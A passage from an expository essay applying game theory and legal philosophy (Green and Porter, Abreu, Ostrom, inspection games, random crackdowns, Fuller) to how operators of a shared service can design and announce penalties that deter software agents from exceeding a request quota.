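3. If the price is below the trigger, they all switch to their Cournot outputs, the amounts that each would choose if it cared only about its current profit. They keep this up for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime.
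4. They then return to the restricted shares.

A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes a punishment phase slightly more likely. The agreement holds if these two effects exactly balance at the agreed output.

For agents patient enough to count later rounds in full, Green and Porter's formula for a firm's value reduces to an average payoff per round of

w + (u − w)/(1 + kF)

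Here u is the payoff in a normal round, w the payoff in a punishment round, k the number of punishment rounds, and F the probability that a normal round triggers punishment. Suppose that ten agents share the service and observe only its response time, which exceeds an agreed threshold in 2% of rounds when everyone complies and in 25% when one agent breaches. Relative to full compliance, w is −6, and u is 0 for an agent that complies and 4 for one that breaches. With three punishment rounds, an agent averages −0.34 by complying and −0.29 by breaching, so it breaches. With four, the averages are −0.44 and −1.00, so it complies.

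The ten agents go through a four-round punishment about once every 54 rounds even though none of them ever breaches. Green and Porter's firms also punish when no one has breached. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so it infers from a low price only that demand was weak. The firms carry out the punishment anyway because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. A firm also gains nothing by holding back its output on its own during the punishment.

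Green and Porter give the example of a trade association that publishes weekly prices. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week and each punishment lasts ten weeks, there is about one punishment a year. They report that Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s were roughly these values. In this model, the price wars that serve as punishments sustain the cartel, though observers had usually taken them as a sign that it was failing.

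In the quota example, punishing everyone makes the ten agents lose a total of 4.4 units a round on average, and unlike a fine, this loss benefits nobody. Green and Porter note that firms will give up some profit in normal periods to have fewer and shorter punishments. The operators of a quota could similarly loosen it a little, so that agents gain less by exceeding it.

Collective punishment also works badly in large groups. According to Wolitzky, the patience it requires grows almost exponentially with the number of agents. One agent among a thousand barely changes the total, so its breach hardly affects the chance of crossing the threshold. A threshold sensitive enough to detect that breach would be crossed constantly. Evidence about individuals largely removes this difficulty. Wolitzky notes that accurate checks on some randomly chosen agents each round can be enough, if the number checked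 is large enough for the group's size and the agents' patience.

### Short, severe punishments

Abreu showed in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) that a credible threat can be harsher than permanent reversion. In his stick-and-carrot punishments, firms first earn less than they would under ordinary competition (the stick), then return to cooperation (the carrot). In passages that the blogger yyasuda (2005) quotes in *A note on Abreu (1986)*, Abreu calls the best punishment of this type more severe than a return to Cournot outputs, and the carrot is the most profitable agreement that the punishment itself can sustain.

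Two firms with no production costs illustrate the difference. The price is 1 minus their total output. If each sells 1/4, each earns 1/8, the most they can earn with equal shares. A firm that cheats sells 3/8 and earns 9/64, a gain of 1/64. Under Cournot competition each would earn 1/9. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* works out how patient the firms must be under two of the responses below, and a formula in *Application*, an MIT OpenCourseWare chapter on cartels, gives the last figure.

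| Response to cheating | Lowest discount factor that deters |
|---|---|
| Cournot outputs for ever | 0.53 |
| One round with each firm selling 3/8, then Cournot outputs for ever | 0.39 |
| One round of flooding the market until the price is zero, then back to the agreement | 0.13 |

Flooding the market as punishment costs the cheating firm its whole profit of 1/8 in the next round, eight times what it gained by cheating. A permanent return to competition costs it only 1/72 a round, so the firm has to care about many later rounds for the losses to outweigh the gain.

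These figures are for firms that see each other's outputs exactly. With noisy evidence, a short punishment still deters less patient agents, but it does not reduce the losses from false alarms. For patient agents in the quota example, one punishment round with a loss of about 18 units would replace between three and four rounds with a loss of 6 units each. A compliant agent would lose an average of about 0.35 units a round under either punishment.

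### Waiting for a second flag

Operators who can attribute breaches to individual agents can punish one agent and leave the rest alone. They still have to decide how much evidence to wait for. Suppose that they review each agent's record every ten rounds and impose at most one charge per review. At the quota's detection and false-alarm rates, and with independent errors, an agent that breaches in every round collects at least one flag with probability

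1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.944

A compliant agent receives at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183. If the operators wait for two flags before responding, the probability of a response falls to 0.756 for the violator and 0.016 for the compliant agent. Waiting reduces their chance of catching the violator by a fifth and the risk to a compliant agent by a factor of eleven.

The persistent violator gains 40 units over the ten rounds. If the operators cannot take this gain back, the charge times the difference between the two probabilities must be at least 40. The table compares both rules with a separate fine for every flag.

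| Rule | Charge that deters a breach in every round | Expected loss to a compliant agent over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A fine for every flag | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| One charge if there is at least one flag | 52.6 | 9.6 |
| One charge if there are at least two flags | 54.1 | 0.9 |

Waiting for a second flag hardly changes the penalty that is needed, but it removes about nine-tenths of the burden on compliant agents.

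However, at a charge of 54.1 units, the two-flag rule does not deter an agent that breaches only once or twice in ten rounds. A single breach raises its chance of collecting two flags only from 1.6% to 5.1%, which adds 1.9 units to its expected charge. The agent gains 4 units from the breach, so it comes out ahead, and two breaches are slightly more profitable. To deter such occasional breaches as well, the operators must raise the charge to about 114 units. A compliant agent then expects to lose 1.8 units over ten rounds, still only half of what it loses when every flag draws a fine. The one-flag rule easily deters the first breach, but once an agent has a flag, further breaches in the same ten rounds add nothing to its charge.

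This calculation assumes that agents do not learn about their flags before the review. An agent that knew it had reached the tenth round with a clean record could breach without risking the penalty, since it could collect only one more flag. The operators can prevent this by counting the flags from the latest ten rounds after every round, so that a flag still counts nine rounds later.

Economists found a similar advantage in narrow triggers for cartels. yyasuda (2010), in *green porter model and aps1986*, quotes Pearce's explanation that a milder punishment triggered by a wider set of signals generally wastes value compared with a severe response to strong evidence, because the wider set separates good behaviour from bad less well.

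### Choosing the response

Operators can respond with measures other than fines. The main alternatives differ in what operators must know before they act and in what happens when they are wrong.

| Response | What the operators must know | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Who breached | A payment that they can refund |
| Repair of the harm | Who breached, whom it hurt and by how much | A payment to users who lost nothing |
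| Suspension | Who breached | Work that the agent cannot do in the meantime |
| Exclusion | Who breached, and whether a newcomer is the same agent under another name | All the agent's later work on the service |
| A safe default for everyone | Only that something is wrong | Slower work for the whole group |

Repair puts the other users back where they were, but by itself it deters too little. A breach does 10 units of damage and gains the agent 4. If the agent pays for the damage only when the operators catch it, breaching raises its expected payment by just 2.3 units. To deter the breach when they cannot recover the gain, the operators have to add a penalty of at least 7.4 units to the 10. They also have to verify the damage independently, because users who receive compensation have a reason to report breaches that never happened.

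A safe default is a planned version of Green and Porter's punishment phase. When the service slows down, each host could answer only a few requests per agent until the pool recovers. Hosts can do this without any information about what the others have served, so it is a sensible emergency measure. It is a poor routine penalty because the culprit loses no more than anyone else.

Exclusion is very sensitive to errors. If the operators expelled agents permanently at the first flag, a persistent violator would last four rounds on average and a compliant agent would last 50. After 100 rounds, the operators would have expelled 87% of the compliant agents.

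### Mild or severe at first

Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, found that long-lived arrangements tend to use graduated sanctions. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary of her findings, explains that the penalty is likely to depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Her argument in *Governing the Commons* (1990) relies on what she calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people keep a rule as long as they believe most others do too. A small penalty can support this belief as well as a large one can, because it shows somebody noticed the breach.

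Uncertain evidence also gives a statistical reason to start with a mild response. Suppose that 5 of 100 agents exceed the quota in every round and the other 95 always comply. Over ten rounds, the operators flag about 22 agents at least once, and 17 of these are innocent. They flag about five agents at least twice, and only one or two of these are innocent. A severe response to a single flag would therefore fall mostly on compliant agents. A warning or a request for an explanation does them little harm and gives the operators time to collect more evidence.

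The case for a severe first response comes from models in which the evidence is perfect. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that a group can sustain any sustainable outcome by fixing one punishment for each player and applying it after any deviation by that player. The group does not need to "make the punishment fit the crime", because the threat deters every deviation and the punishment is never carried out. Reducing it for first offences only weakens deterrence. Graduated sanctions also give agents a reason to offend once, while the penalty is mild, and a developer who can register new agents cheaply can use a new one for each offence and receive the mild penalty every time.

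Much of this disagreement depends on the quality of the evidence. Abreu's argument holds if a flag is close to proof, identities are hard to replace, and nobody ever has a good reason to breach. If agents sometimes face emergencies, some breaches will happen whatever the threat, and Stigler's reason for graduated penalties applies. Most first flags under the quota are mistakes, so its operator should warn at the first flag and reserve the heavy penalty for repeated ones. If a first breach could do irreparable harm, there may be no second round in which to escalate, so the operator should suspend the agent at once and investigate before deciding on a penalty. An innocent agent then loses only a short period of work.

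However the response starts, an agent needs a path back to good standing. Abreu's firms accept punishment because cooperation resumes afterwards. An agent that can never recover its standing has nothing to lose from further breaches. Records must also expire, or errors will eventually exclude everyone. If any two flags led to exclusion, however far apart, a compliant agent would be excluded after 100 rounds on average. If the two flags had to fall within the same ten rounds, it would be excluded after about 350.

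Returning to good standing must also be more attractive than starting again under a new name. Wolitzky points out that an agent that can quit and rejoin will never accept worse treatment than a newcomer gets. He describes a remedy by Friedman and Resnick in which newcomers deal on unfavourable terms until they have established themselves. For the quota, a new agent could begin with a fraction of the normal allowance. The scheme disadvantages honest newcomers too, even when it works.

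### Agents that stay just below the threshold

A fixed threshold can become the effective limit. Suppose the quota is 100 requests a round and the operators, to allow for errors, act only when they measure more than 120. If their count is exact, an agent can take 120 every round without triggering a response.

The firms in Green and Porter's model know the trigger price but cannot exploit it in this way, because demand moves the price at random and every extra unit of output raises the risk of punishment. Measurement noise has the same effect on the quota. If the measurements vary around the true number with a standard deviation of 10, the operators flag an agent that takes 100 requests about 2% of the time, one that takes 110 about 16% of the time, and one that takes 120 half the time.

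The penalty must still be large enough to deter a small excess. Suppose each extra request is worth 0.3 units. An agent that makes 13 extra requests gains about 4 units, and the operators flag it about a quarter of the time, so the fine of 17.4 units removes nearly all the profit. But an agent that makes only seven extra requests gains 2.1 units and raises its risk of being flagged by only seven percentage points, which leaves it about 0.8 units ahead. The fine would have to reach about 50 units to make even one extra request unprofitable.

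Better measurement is usually cheaper than a fine of that size. Independent errors largely cancel over 100 rounds, so the average is off by about one request instead of ten. The operators can then lower the threshold from 120 to an average of 102 and charge an agent that exceeds it for its entire measured excess. An agent that takes seven extra requests every round is almost certain to pay for all of them, but other users bear the damage until the 100 rounds are over. Operators can also conceal the threshold, but honest agents then cannot tell how close they are to it.

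### Carrying out a costly threat

An enforcer may prefer to forgive once a punishment is due. If the ten agents carry out their four-round punishment, they will lose 240 units in total and cannot undo whatever happened. They would all be better off if they agreed to skip it, which economists call renegotiation. But if agents expect the group to skip the punishment, the threat no longer deters anyone. An operator about to suspend a major customer faces the same temptation to forgive.

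One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. In the MIT OpenCourseWare chapter, firms with production costs have to punish by flooding the market at a loss. A firm could save money by producing nothing that round, but the punishment would then restart and delay the return to cooperation. With suitably chosen outputs, the firm does better by taking the loss now. This stops a single firm from shirking, but all the firms could still agree to skip the punishment.

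To prevent such an agreement, the response can reward the agents who would have to consent to it. If the violator must pay 10 units to the other users, they lose that payment by forgiving the violation. They have no such reason to insist on a pause that also hurts them. Repair therefore makes the response more credible, even though it deters too little by itself.

Automatic execution removes the decision, as when Grossi and colleagues have a program issue every fine. The program also acts on every false alarm, so the operators need a way to correct mistakes that doesn't let them forgive real violations. For example, the program could take the fine immediately and hold it while a reviewer checks the logs. The reviewer could refund the fine only if the flag was wrong, not because the customer is important. The operators could still escape the commitment by changing the program, so its firmness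 depends on how tightly such changes are restricted.

### Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice

On an open network, an agent may deal with a stranger each time. The victim of a breach cannot retaliate if it never meets the culprit again. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) examines whether the rest of the community can retaliate instead.

In the model described in *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023), agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs drawn at random each round. They do not know whom they are playing or what happens in other pairs. Under Kandori's contagion strategy, an agent cooperates until it encounters a defection and then defects against everyone. Its next partner does the same, so defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it. If agents are patient enough, this prospect deters them from defecting first.

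But the victim may not want to pass the punishment on, because early in an outbreak almost everyone else still cooperates, and the victim can slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate. Kandori showed that agents will carry out the punishment if they lose enough by cooperating with a defector, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows. The strategy is also fragile, because a single mistake eventually ends all cooperation.

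Ellison (1994) fixed part of this with a random amnesty. After each round, a public random draw may restore cooperation everywhere. If the chance of amnesty is one in five, an outbreak lasts five rounds on average. The amnesty also makes agents more willing to punish, since they gain less from slowing an outbreak that will soon end. Ellison chose the probability so that the remaining threat is just strong enough to deter a first defection. This arrangement survives mistakes, but as Wolitzky points out, only if they are rare across the whole group. With 100 agents that each err in 2% of rounds, a new outbreak would start almost as soon as the previous one ended.

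Even without errors, punishment takes time to spread through a large group. The number of agents affected by an initial defection can at most double each round, so it takes about 20 rounds to reach everyone in a group of a million. For any fixed level of patience, there is a group size at which the punishment arrives too late to deter defection.

A few agents that always defect do even more damage. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that when agents are anonymous and each may be one that always defects, cooperation is impossible in large groups under fairly mild assumptions. One more defector hardly changes what the group experiences, so an ordinary agent can imitate the defectors with little consequence. Letting agents recognise one another does not help much if each pair meets too rarely. Splitting into smaller groups helps, but the members lose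 the gains from dealing with outsiders.

Kandori's other main result is more useful to a designer. If every agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates it systematically, patient agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Agents can check a stranger's label and refuse to deal with a violator, so only the violator is punished. The update rule must distinguish justified refusals from breaches, or agents that punish a violator will lose their own good standing. Wolitzky adds that gossip can serve a similar purpose if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else.

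Labels depend on honest reports, which agents may have reasons not to give. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers retaliated against negative ratings in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. A cheated buyer might therefore not report it, to protect their own record. In 2008 eBay switched to a system that rates only sellers, probably for this reason.

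## Theory of announcement: what agents should be told

An unannounced penalty cannot deter an agent until the agent has paid it and worked out what it was for. Suppose the operators of the quota take back the gain from each breach they detect and add a fine of 12 units, but never mention the fine. An agent that breaches in every round first pays it after four rounds on average. Counting only the breaches up to each agent's first fine, 100 such agents exceed the quota about 400 times and do 4,000 units of damage. An agent also learns very little from one fine. If it has gained 4 units three times and then lost 12, it has broken even and has no clear reason to stop. About one agent in ten will get through eight breaches without a fine, and may conclude that there isn't one.

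Telling agents in advance avoids most of this damage, though the best timing is less obvious when they can also find out by trying. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024) models a sender who wants to dissuade someone from an act whose payoff that person can learn by doing it. If the sender can observe, even imperfectly, what the person did in the first of two periods, the best plan includes disclosing information in the second. One possible reason is that an agent has less to learn from a trial breach if it expects to be told the answer soon anyway.

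### The value of a credible inspection rate

According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Dresher and Kuhn first analysed inspection games for arms reduction treaties, where one side may want to cheat in secret and the other has to plan its inspections. The same game fits the quota with a few simplifying assumptions. In each round, the operators decide whether to inspect an agent while the agent decides whether to breach. An inspection costs 1 unit and always stops a breach in time to prevent the damage of 10. A caught agent loses its gain and pays a fine of 12. There are no false alarms, and the operators do not count fines as income.

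| | Agent complies | Agent breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Operators inspect | Operators −1, agent 0 | Operators −1, agent −12 |
| Operators do not inspect | Operators 0, agent 0 | Operators −10, agent 4 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the operators always inspected, the agent would comply and the inspections would be wasted, but the agent would breach if they never inspected, and they would then do better to inspect. In equilibrium, each side therefore randomises so that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour. With an inspection probability p, the agent expects 4(1 − p) − 12p from a breach, which is zero at p = 0.25. With a breach probability b, the operators lose 1 by inspecting and 10b by not inspecting, and these are equal at b = 0.1. So the operators inspect 25% of the time, the agent breaches 10% of the time, and the operators lose an average of 1 unit a round.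 A quarter of that loss comes from inspections and the rest from missed breaches.

Maschler changed the game in 1966 by letting the inspector announce an inspection probability and commit to it. If the operators credibly announce slightly more than 25%, a breach no longer benefits the agent, so it complies. The operators now lose only about 0.25 units a round. They inspect almost exactly as often as before, so the whole improvement comes from the agent's response. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that this holds for any game with the same structure of preferences, if the inspector prefers compliance to a breach at the equilibrium inspection rate. The agent's expected payoff is the same in both versions, and in this example it is zero.

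Commitment also determines whether a larger fine reduces the operators' loss. Without commitment, the breach rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the damage it averts, whatever the fine. If the operators tripled the fine to 36 units, they could inspect only 10% of the time, but agents would still breach 10% of the time and the operators would still lose 1 unit a round. With an announced rate, tripling the fine cuts their loss from 0.25 units a round to 0.1. Becker's saving from rare checks and large fines therefore depends on agents believing that the checks will happen.

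The assumption that an inspection averts the damage favors operators who cannot commit. If they read the logs only after the service has slowed down, an inspection loses them 1 unit and prevents no damage in that round. In a single round they would therefore never inspect, agents would always breach, and the operators would lose 10 units. Announcing a 25% inspection rate would still reduce the loss to 0.25 units if they kept to it.

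Keeping the commitment to inspect is the difficult part, because once every agent complies, each inspection finds nothing and the operators could save a unit by skipping it. In Maschler's version, the inspector uses a roulette wheel or some other device whose odds the other side can verify. The operators of a network could tie inspections to a random number that anyone can check and publish a record of carrying them out. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, regard this kind of leadership as natural for an inspector. An agent is less able to lead because, as von Stengel points out, it cannot openly declare that it will break the rules.

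The operators also need a reasonable estimate of how much an agent gains from a breach. If an agent actually gains 6 units, a 25% inspection rate leaves it 1.5 units ahead on average, so it breaches every time and the operators lose 7.75 units a round. Deterring it requires an inspection rate just above one in three, which uses less than a tenth of a unit more than inspecting at 25%. An operator who is unsure about agents' gains should therefore announce a rate well above the estimated minimum.

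### Inspections that agents can count

In Dresher's original game, the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count the inspections. Von Stengel extends the game to agents that may breach repeatedly until the inspector catches them, which ends the game. If the operators have one inspection for four rounds, his formula gives a probability of 1/7 for using it in the first round and, if it is still unused, 1/6 in the second and 1/5 in the third. If the operators commit to this schedule, the agent complies until the inspection has been used, then breaches in every remaining round, for an average of about 0.86 breaches over the four rounds.

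If the operators instead decide independently each round whether to inspect, with a probability just over 25%, they use about one inspection on average across the four rounds and deter every breach. They may need two or three inspections in an unlucky stretch, but the agent can never conclude that the budget has run out. Von Stengel suggests a similar extension, a treaty that fixes an overall inspection frequency and a public randomisation device instead of a number of visits. Operators with a fixed budget can get nearly the same effect by hiding inspections that found nothing, since an audit of stored logs need not leave any trace the agent can see. If they place their one audit at random among the four rounds, a compliant agent still faces a 25% chance in each, because it can't tell whether the audit has already happened.

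### Agents that may not be listening

Security researchers have used announced random strategies to plan real patrols. At Los Angeles International Airport, a program called ARMOR helps police randomise checkpoints and dog patrols, and a similar system assigns US air marshals to flights. Both treat the defender as a Stackelberg leader, meaning a player who commits first. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain why a leader never does worse than it would in its best equilibrium if both players moved at once. The leader can commit to the strategy it would have played in that equilibrium, and the usual definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent opponent chooses the response that is best for the leader.

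But an attacker may not have watched the patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the defender's best choice in security games where a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. In these games, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy without commitment. The result fails if an attacker can strike several targets at once. The quota for a single agent is like the games where the result holds, since the inspection rate is 25% with or without the announcement. Operators who publish this rate can keep it for agents that never read the announcement, although those agents may still breach. A developer who runs many agents is more like an attacker who can strike several targets, and operators would have to analyse that case separately.

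Another practical advantage of an announcement is that an agent needs to know only the published inspection rate and its own gains and losses. Without one, the agent has to know the operators' costs to work out how often they will inspect.

### When there are too few checks to deter everyone

Suppose the operators can carry out only 1.5 inspections a round for ten agents. If they spread these evenly, each agent faces a 15% chance of inspection, and a breach has an expected gain of 1.6 units. If the operators announced this rate honestly, all ten agents would learn that they can expect to gain from a breach.

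*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows how to get more deterrence from the same resources. In its example, the police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half the citizens never commit crimes, and the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. Checking people at random deters nobody, so 50 people offend. If the police instead announce that they will check all the brown-eyed citizens, who are half the population and no more criminal than the rest, the only offenders left are the 25 crime-prone people with other eye colours. The announcement deters people even though everyone knows who will be checked, whereas some criminologists had explained crackdowns as a bluff that makes people overestimate the risk at other times.

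For the quota, the operators could draw six names at random each round and announce that they will inspect each of the six with a probability of 25%. This uses the same 1.5 inspections. If we assume that an exactly indifferent agent complies, six agents comply and four breach, so the damage falls from 85 units to 40. The announcement is essential because if the operators kept the names secret, every agent would again face a 15% chance of inspection.

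Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, reach the same goal by designing the messages drivers receive. A driver parks illegally if she thinks the chance of a fine is below one third. An inspector is nearby only a quarter of the time, so with no information she always parks illegally. Truthfully telling her each time whether an inspector is near would deter her a quarter of the time. If the city instead sends a "high risk" message whenever an inspector is near and two thirds of the time when none is, she receives it three quarters of the time. The message deters her each time because the chance of a fine after receiving it is exactly one third.

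The operators of the quota can copy this. They inspect 15 out of 100 decisions by agents. They send "high" before those 15 and before 45 of the other 85, and "as usual" before the remaining 40. An agent that hears "high" knows its chance of inspection is 15 in 60, or 25%.

| What the operators disclose | Share of agents that comply |
|---|---|
| The overall rate of 15% | 0% |
| Each inspection, to the agent concerned, before it acts | 15% |
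| Which six of the ten agents face a 25% rate | 60% |
| A "high" or "as usual" message to each agent | 60% |

The last two rows give the same result because both divide the same number of inspections into portions just large enough to deter. No honest scheme with these numbers can exceed 60%, because with an average risk of 15%, at most 60% of agents can face a 25% risk. Messages are useful when operators do not control where their inspections fall, for instance because logs arrive from only some hosts in each round. A crackdown requires operators to choose the targets.

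Both the crackdown and messaging schemes require agents to know the policy and believe it. Hernández and Neeman argue that a city has a reason to stay honest, because drivers would stop responding if they discovered it was sending "high" too often. Drivers must also be unable to move their offence to a safer time or place. Eeckhout and colleagues explicitly assume this, and people cannot change their eye colour, but an agent can easily postpone a batch of requests until its name is off the list. A developer with several agents could also move the work to one that the operators didn't name.

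The other condition for concentrating checks to help is that a little enforcement does almost nothing and a larger amount does a lot, as when all ten agents have the same threshold of 25%. If most agents had smaller gains, so that a 15% chance already deterred eight of the ten, naming six agents would reduce compliance from eight to six. Hernández and Neeman think the first pattern is plausible. They cite an experiment in Kansas City, where doubling police patrols had almost no measurable effect on street crime, and a later one in Minneapolis, where doubling them in small "hot spots" reduced total crime by 6% to 13%. But they still consider the response to enforcement an empirical question, and software may not respond as drivers do.

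Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding as a model for school exams. Critics worry that pupils who know what will be on a test will study only that. Lazear argues that whether to tell them depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. Pupils who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, so teachers should tell them exactly what the test requires. Otherwise, they might decide that no single topic is likely enough to come up to be worth studying. Similarly, agents under the quota should be told where checks will fall when breaches are tempting and checks are scarce. When uniform checks are enough to deter everyone, revealing their location would only free agents who won't be checked to breach.

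Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders combine the two approaches. They announce the stretch of highway and the six-hour period they will monitor, but not the direction of traffic or the exact hours, and they hide the radar machine so that drivers don't slow down only beside it. Eeckhout and colleagues note that these police can process only a limited number of tickets, which makes crackdowns even more attractive. Crackdowns produce few tickets because drivers who know they are in the monitored group mostly obey, and the police rarely check the others. In the quota example, uniform checks would produce 1.5 cases a round, while a crackdown on six agents produces none.

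### Hiding the enforcer's strength

Plainclothes police are useful because an offender can't tell how many officers are present. Guo, An and colleagues compare this kind of secrecy with public commitment in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*. In their example, a police station protects three districts and has either one or two patrols on a given day, with equal probability. An attacker who strikes an unguarded district gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount.

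On a day with two patrols, police who reveal both have to guard all three districts part of the time, and they lose 1.5 on average. If they always hide one patrol instead, the attacker sees a single patrol whatever the day. The attacker understands that the police may be hiding a patrol, but still judges that A and B are the best targets. The police can then put both patrols there and lose nothing.

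Whether the defender should hide or reveal its resources depends on how closely one side's gains match the other's losses. Guo and colleagues prove that when they match exactly, hiding resources is at least as good for the defender as revealing them and committing. When they change one number in their example, so that the police gain 8 by intercepting an attack on C, police who commit publicly can steer the attacker towards C and expect a gain of 0.5, while secrecy still gives them zero.

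Under the quota, the operators gain nothing from the 12 units that a caught agent loses, so this is far from a game of opposed interests. Another difference probably matters more: an agent under a quota can comply, whereas the attacker in these games always attacks something and the police can influence only where. Secrecy about how many log auditors are at work therefore makes most sense against someone who intends to flood the service whatever the penalty. If an agent would comply when it had nothing to gain from breaching, the operators do better to show it that it has nothing to gain.

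### Public law and rules for officials

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued for disclosure for reasons other than deterrence. In The Morality of Law (1964), he listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. One is to keep the rules secret from the people who have to follow them, and another is to let officials act differently from the published rules. Fuller knew that few citizens read statutes, but he wanted them published so that people could criticise them and check whether officials were applying them. In a network of software agents, this argument applies mainly to the deployers, who need to know the terms before they put down a deposit and must be able to contest a fine.

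In the Harvard Law Review in 1984, Meir Dan-Cohen questioned whether the public has to be told every rule that officials use. He imagined the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms. The public hears conduct rules, which say how to behave, and the officials hear decision rules, which say how to judge what people did. The defence of duress shows why a legislator might want this separation. The legislator wants people to resist threats, and so tells them that crime is forbidden, but also wants judges to excuse someone who gave in to a threat that few could have resisted. If the public hears about the excuse, some people will give in too easily or invent threats. In practice the public hears some of what officials are told, but Dan-Cohen claimed that the law sometimes achieves part of the separation.

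The quota already contains a rule of each kind if agents hear that the limit is 100 requests and the program issues fines only above 120. The emergency waiver for urgent jobs could be another decision rule. An agent that knew exactly which excuse the reviewers accept could give that excuse every time.

Fuller's second demand suggests a limit on this. A hidden margin that makes enforcement more lenient than the published rule does not harm an agent that relied on the rule. But if the operators published a limit of 100 and fined agents above 90, they would punish agents for doing what the rule allowed. Operators can also use hidden leniency to favour important customers, so someone independent should be able to see the decision rules and the cases. A messaging scheme like Hernández and Neeman's passes Fuller's test more easily than it may seem to, because the operators publish the policy in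 full and keep only its daily application to themselves.

Separation is also harder to maintain when the agents are software. A developer can run copies of an agent at 105, 115 and 125 requests, see which are penalized, and find the threshold within a few rounds.

### Deciding on each disclosure

How much to tell agents depends on how they make decisions. A calculating agent compares expected gains and losses. An agent that learns by trial repeats actions that were rewarded, and responds to announcements only if its designer has included them in its input. A rule-following agent complies with a rule because it is a rule, without calculating the odds. A deployed agent may combine these traits, and the operators of an open network will usually have to deal with a mix of agents.

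The theory gives no reason to hide the rule from agents. A rule-following agent cannot comply with a quota it doesn't know, and a calculating agent cannot work out which of its actions risk a penalty. Publishing the rule is least useful to an agent that learns by trial and error, but its deployer can use the information to keep it within the limit. Fuller's argument applies most directly to the rule.

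Operators should tell calculating agents the size of the penalty if it is large enough to deter them. At a detection rate of 25%, a fine of 5 units leaves a breach 1.75 units in profit, and announcing the fine would show every agent that a breach is profitable. Withholding the figure helps only while agents believe the fine is larger than it is. Agents that learn by trial need to experience the penalty or receive it as part of a training signal, so a published number may not affect them. Rule-following agents can come to treat a stated fine as the price of a breach instead of treating compliance as a duty, as parents did when Israeli day-care centres began to fine them for coming late. Operators who expect such agents could state the prohibition prominently and put the fine in the terms of service, where a deployer can still find it.

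**The trigger and the detection rate** belong to the same item on the operators' list, but the theory treats them differently. A detection rate above the deterrence threshold is worth announcing to calculating agents, and the inspection game shows how much a credible announcement can save. If the rate is too low, operators may prefer to say nothing, but a calculating agent can infer the low rate from their silence, because operators with a high rate would have published it. Silence therefore hides a low rate only from agents that don't reason this way, or when operators could not prove a high rate even if they had one.

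The exact trigger is the best candidate for secrecy because, as Reid and colleagues point out, calculating agents would otherwise aim just below it. Secrecy only delays an agent that learns by trial, so the operators still need a charge that deters small excesses. A rule-following agent needs to know only the quota. The operators can still publish the kind of evidence they use and how they test it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that can raise false alarms, and assumes that the inspector announces the procedures to the other side beforehand. Under reasonable assumptions, the other side then complies. A published procedure also gives a wrongly accused agent a basis for appeal.

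If operators have enough inspections to deter every agent, they should not reveal when each inspection will take place. A calculating agent would comply in the announced round and breach in the others, and an agent that learns by trial and error would learn to comply only when warned. Advance notice becomes useful when there are too few inspections to deter every agent, all agents need roughly the same risk to deter them, and none can shift its work to another round or another agent. Rule-following agents would have complied anyway, but an "as usual" message amounts to a temporary suspension of enforcement and may suggest to them that the rule doesn't matter.

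**Penalties already imposed.** A public record of breaches and fines is most useful to agents that learn from experience, provided their designers let them learn from other agents' experience too. If 100 agents breach in the same round, a newcomer that reads the record sees as many trials as it could make itself in 100 rounds. For calculating agents, the record is evidence that the operators carry out their threats. This evidence disappears when deterrence succeeds, because an empty list of fines looks the same whether everyone complied or nobody checked. Operators who announce an inspection rate should therefore also publish how many inspections they made, including those that found nothing. They can publish these counts in batches and without naming the agents, so that nobody can tell when a particular agent was inspected. The record should also leave out the exact measurements behind each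 fine. If every entry listed the number of requests, the lowest figures would soon settle just above 120 and reveal the trigger. A fined agent still needs its own figure to appeal, and a developer with enough agents can work out the trigger from their figures.

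## Simulations with programmed and learning agents

Every calculation about penalties so far assumes something about how agents decide. In a simulation, the researcher codes that assumption as a decision rule, sets the payoffs, chooses what each agent can observe and lets the agents interact for thousands of rounds. The researcher can then remove one part of a mechanism and rerun the simulation to see whether that part was responsible for the effect. But the agents can react only in ways that their rule allows, so the results may not carry over to agents that learn differently.

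### Who punishes when punishing is costly

The quota's operators are outsiders whose job is to enforce it. In many early simulations, agents had to police one another, and Villatoro and colleagues note that an agent usually has to give something up to sanction another. They describe a scheme by the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn in which an agent chooses whether to contribute to the shared good and whether to make others contribute. An agent that contributes but never sanctions anyone is a second-order free-rider, because it benefits from the same social order as the agents that do both, without the effort of sanctioning.

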